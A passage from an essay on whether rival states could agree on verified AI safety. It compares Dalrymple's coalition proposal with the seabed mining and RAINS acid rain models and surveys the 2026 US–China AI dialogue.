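In Dalrymple's 2022 plan, stakeholders make the final decision on deployment by a weighted majority vote or by another procedure that such a majority prefers. A government could therefore check every certificate, find that its needs were not met, and still be outvoted.

The coalition could restrict the vote to policies that meet each party's safety limit throughout that party's own credal set. B might then lose a vote between L and a lottery, but the majority could not impose W against B's limit. That protection would disappear if the majority could also change the merging rule. For instance, switching to the geometric pool of the two governments' midpoints would make W legal. B would therefore need a treaty that required unanimity to change the merging rule or the limit, but this would also give every party a veto over improvements.

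A legislature also has to approve the treaty, and its members will ask questions that a proof checker can't answer. Opponents in B might ask why A gains 23.8 from the lottery and B only 11.2. The two numbers have no common scale in the theory behind the Nash solution, but people in bargaining experiments compared their gains anyway, and voters probably would too. A minister can explain the test-first plan in one sentence, "We tested for the hazard and acted on the result," so it may be easier to defend.

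Ammann treats public acceptance as part of the research problem. She wants specifications close to what the people affected would endorse after reflection, and she asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge. A small proof checker would help a little, because opposition parties and universities could run it themselves, but it would not help them judge the 1% limit.

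### The seabed mining model

Rival states have negotiated over a shared computer model before. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which produced a treaty in 1982, they had to decide how much companies should pay for metals taken from the deep seabed. Nobody had yet mined there commercially, so any estimate of profits was a guess. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of the costs and returns.

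Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the negotiating group on finance, reported that its experts "were immediately confronted with the need to agree on a set of assumptions". The blog Still More Complicated (2011) quotes him and describes the model as a neutral basis for countries to compare proposals. In the same quoted passage, James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar, wrote that the model's effect on the group's work was hard to overestimate.

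Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, studied four negotiations that used models. He found that a model which appears independent and credible can do some of a human mediator's work by helping negotiators learn, suggesting gains for both sides, and letting them change position because they find the model convincing, without conceding to an opponent. In the same way, if the test for H raised no alarm, B could accept W without admitting that its earlier estimate had been wrong.

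Koh reports that the experts agreed on one set of assumptions, and does not mention a formal merger of beliefs, such as an opinion pool or a range that preserved the rival estimates. In Dietrich and List's terms, they seem to have reached a compromise for joint use, which any country could privately doubt. Countries did differ in what they expected. According to Braeuninger and Koenig (2000), Sebenius's later book on the talks considers differences in the parties' probability assessments and risk aversion.

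The model could not settle who should control the seabed. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) covers both the sophisticated agreement on mining finance and the United States' rejection of the results. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) blamed most of the delay in reaching consensus on objections to the mining provisions from the United States and other industrial nations, and noted that the economic prospects for seabed mining seemed to be crumbling at the same time. A 1994 agreement revised the mining rules, but the United States has never ratified the convention, mainly because it objects to the international authority that regulates seabed mining.

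The finance group provided the shared premises that were needed. The United States still found the treaty unacceptable for other reasons, and a better estimate of mining profits would probably not have changed that. *The computer as mediator* had already warned that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

### The acid rain model

In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amounts that crossed their borders, by at least 30% by 1993. Sulphur from power stations and factories was acidifying lakes and soils, often in other countries. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* reports that the countries made this first agreement without an integrated model. They all complied, but critics said the uniform cuts did little to target the environmental damage.

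For the next agreement, negotiators used RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Countries from both Cold War blocs had founded the institute together. *Acidification in Europe* (Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, 1988) describes two ways to run the model. In the first, the user enters a pattern of energy use, and the model estimates where the sulphur lands, how it affects the environment and how much it would cost to reduce it. In the second, the user enters an environmental target, and the model finds the best way to distribute the cuts among countries.

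The target drew on *critical loads*. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition at which long-term harm to ecosystems is unlikely. This limit varies with the soil, so a tonne of sulphur does more damage in some places than in others. Maps of these loads showed negotiators where cuts would help most.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says RAINS was the first computer model to be central to negotiations for a major environmental agreement, the 1994 deal in which, by its count, 35 countries limited sulphur emissions. It also says the model kept negotiators out of "scientific minutiae", and that they could not have reached a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like it. These are IIASA's claims about its own product, and states reached the 1985 agreement without such a model.

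Delegations used the RAINS model to estimate how sulphur travelled and what a given cut would cost, so they no longer had to argue about those questions. Governments still had to choose the target and decide whether to accept their share of the cuts. A safety proof has a similar structure, with the target as the specification and the rest of RAINS as the world model.

The negotiators used RAINS as a common model, and the accounts by IIASA and Alcamo's team don't describe any step that merged national beliefs about acid rain. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* (Suutari, Amann and colleagues, 2001) separately analysed how uncertain inputs affected two of the model's scenarios, but it appeared seven years after the countries signed the 1994 protocol.

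A shared central estimate was easier to accept for sulphur than it would be for H. Scientists had emission records and years of measurements, so a country could check the model against the sulphur deposited on its own soil. If the model was wrong, damage to lakes and forests would continue, but a later protocol could correct the error. A and B have no measurements of p, and their first evidence of an error could be a serious accident.

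### Would a visible bargain beat a race?

Supporters of a joint proof can make a strong case from these episodes. Dalrymple argued that decision-makers would find a coalition more attractive than a race if they could see how it would share the benefits. A formal model can also reveal deals that nobody had proposed. A and B could have spent years negotiating the odds of a lottery, while a solver whose model included the test could have shown them a better plan. Independent checking would also let them start without trusting each other. The RAINS talks suggest that states will make unequal cuts when they can see what the cuts achieve.

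Doubters can reply that the bargain only reflects the balance of power. Under the Nash solution, a party with a better fallback gets a better deal, and a government that expects to win an AI race has the best fallback. Even under the test-first plan, A gets only 34.6, so it would race if it expected more from racing. Secrecy makes agreement harder, because a realistic world model would have to include military systems and cyber capabilities that governments don't disclose to rivals. Distrust would remain even with a valid certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover systems outside the treaty.

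The history supports part of each argument. Shared models seem to have helped states that already wanted a deal to find its terms. I know of no evidence in either case that a state with other objections dropped them because of a model. Neither case involved a technology that could give one side a decisive advantage, so both are weak evidence about rivals in AI.

In 2026, Ammann judged that timely international consensus had become less likely, which partly supports the doubters. ARIA had hoped for consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified gatekeeper, a system that checks the AI's actions against a specification. The programme now aims for resilience, which depends less on agreement because a country that proves its own power grid software secure benefits even if no rival accepts the proof.

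### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, alongside their trade talks. Their presidents then agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents, without technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. At a panel VOA also covered, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, but he thought talking could help both governments understand the risks.

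In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics.

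None of these topics is a shared world model or a joint proof. Testing methods come closest, because two governments that trusted the same test could use it to settle a dispute, as A and B could with the test for H. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri proposes duties for developers to meet before they release a system. These duties would be a step towards a common specification, but they are one writer's proposal.

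After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

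UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It also said Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report.

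A and B began with an agreed definition of a serious accident and a table of its probabilities. Washington and Beijing would need to agree on both before they could merge their beliefs about anything else. The public still does not know what would trigger a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out before the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.
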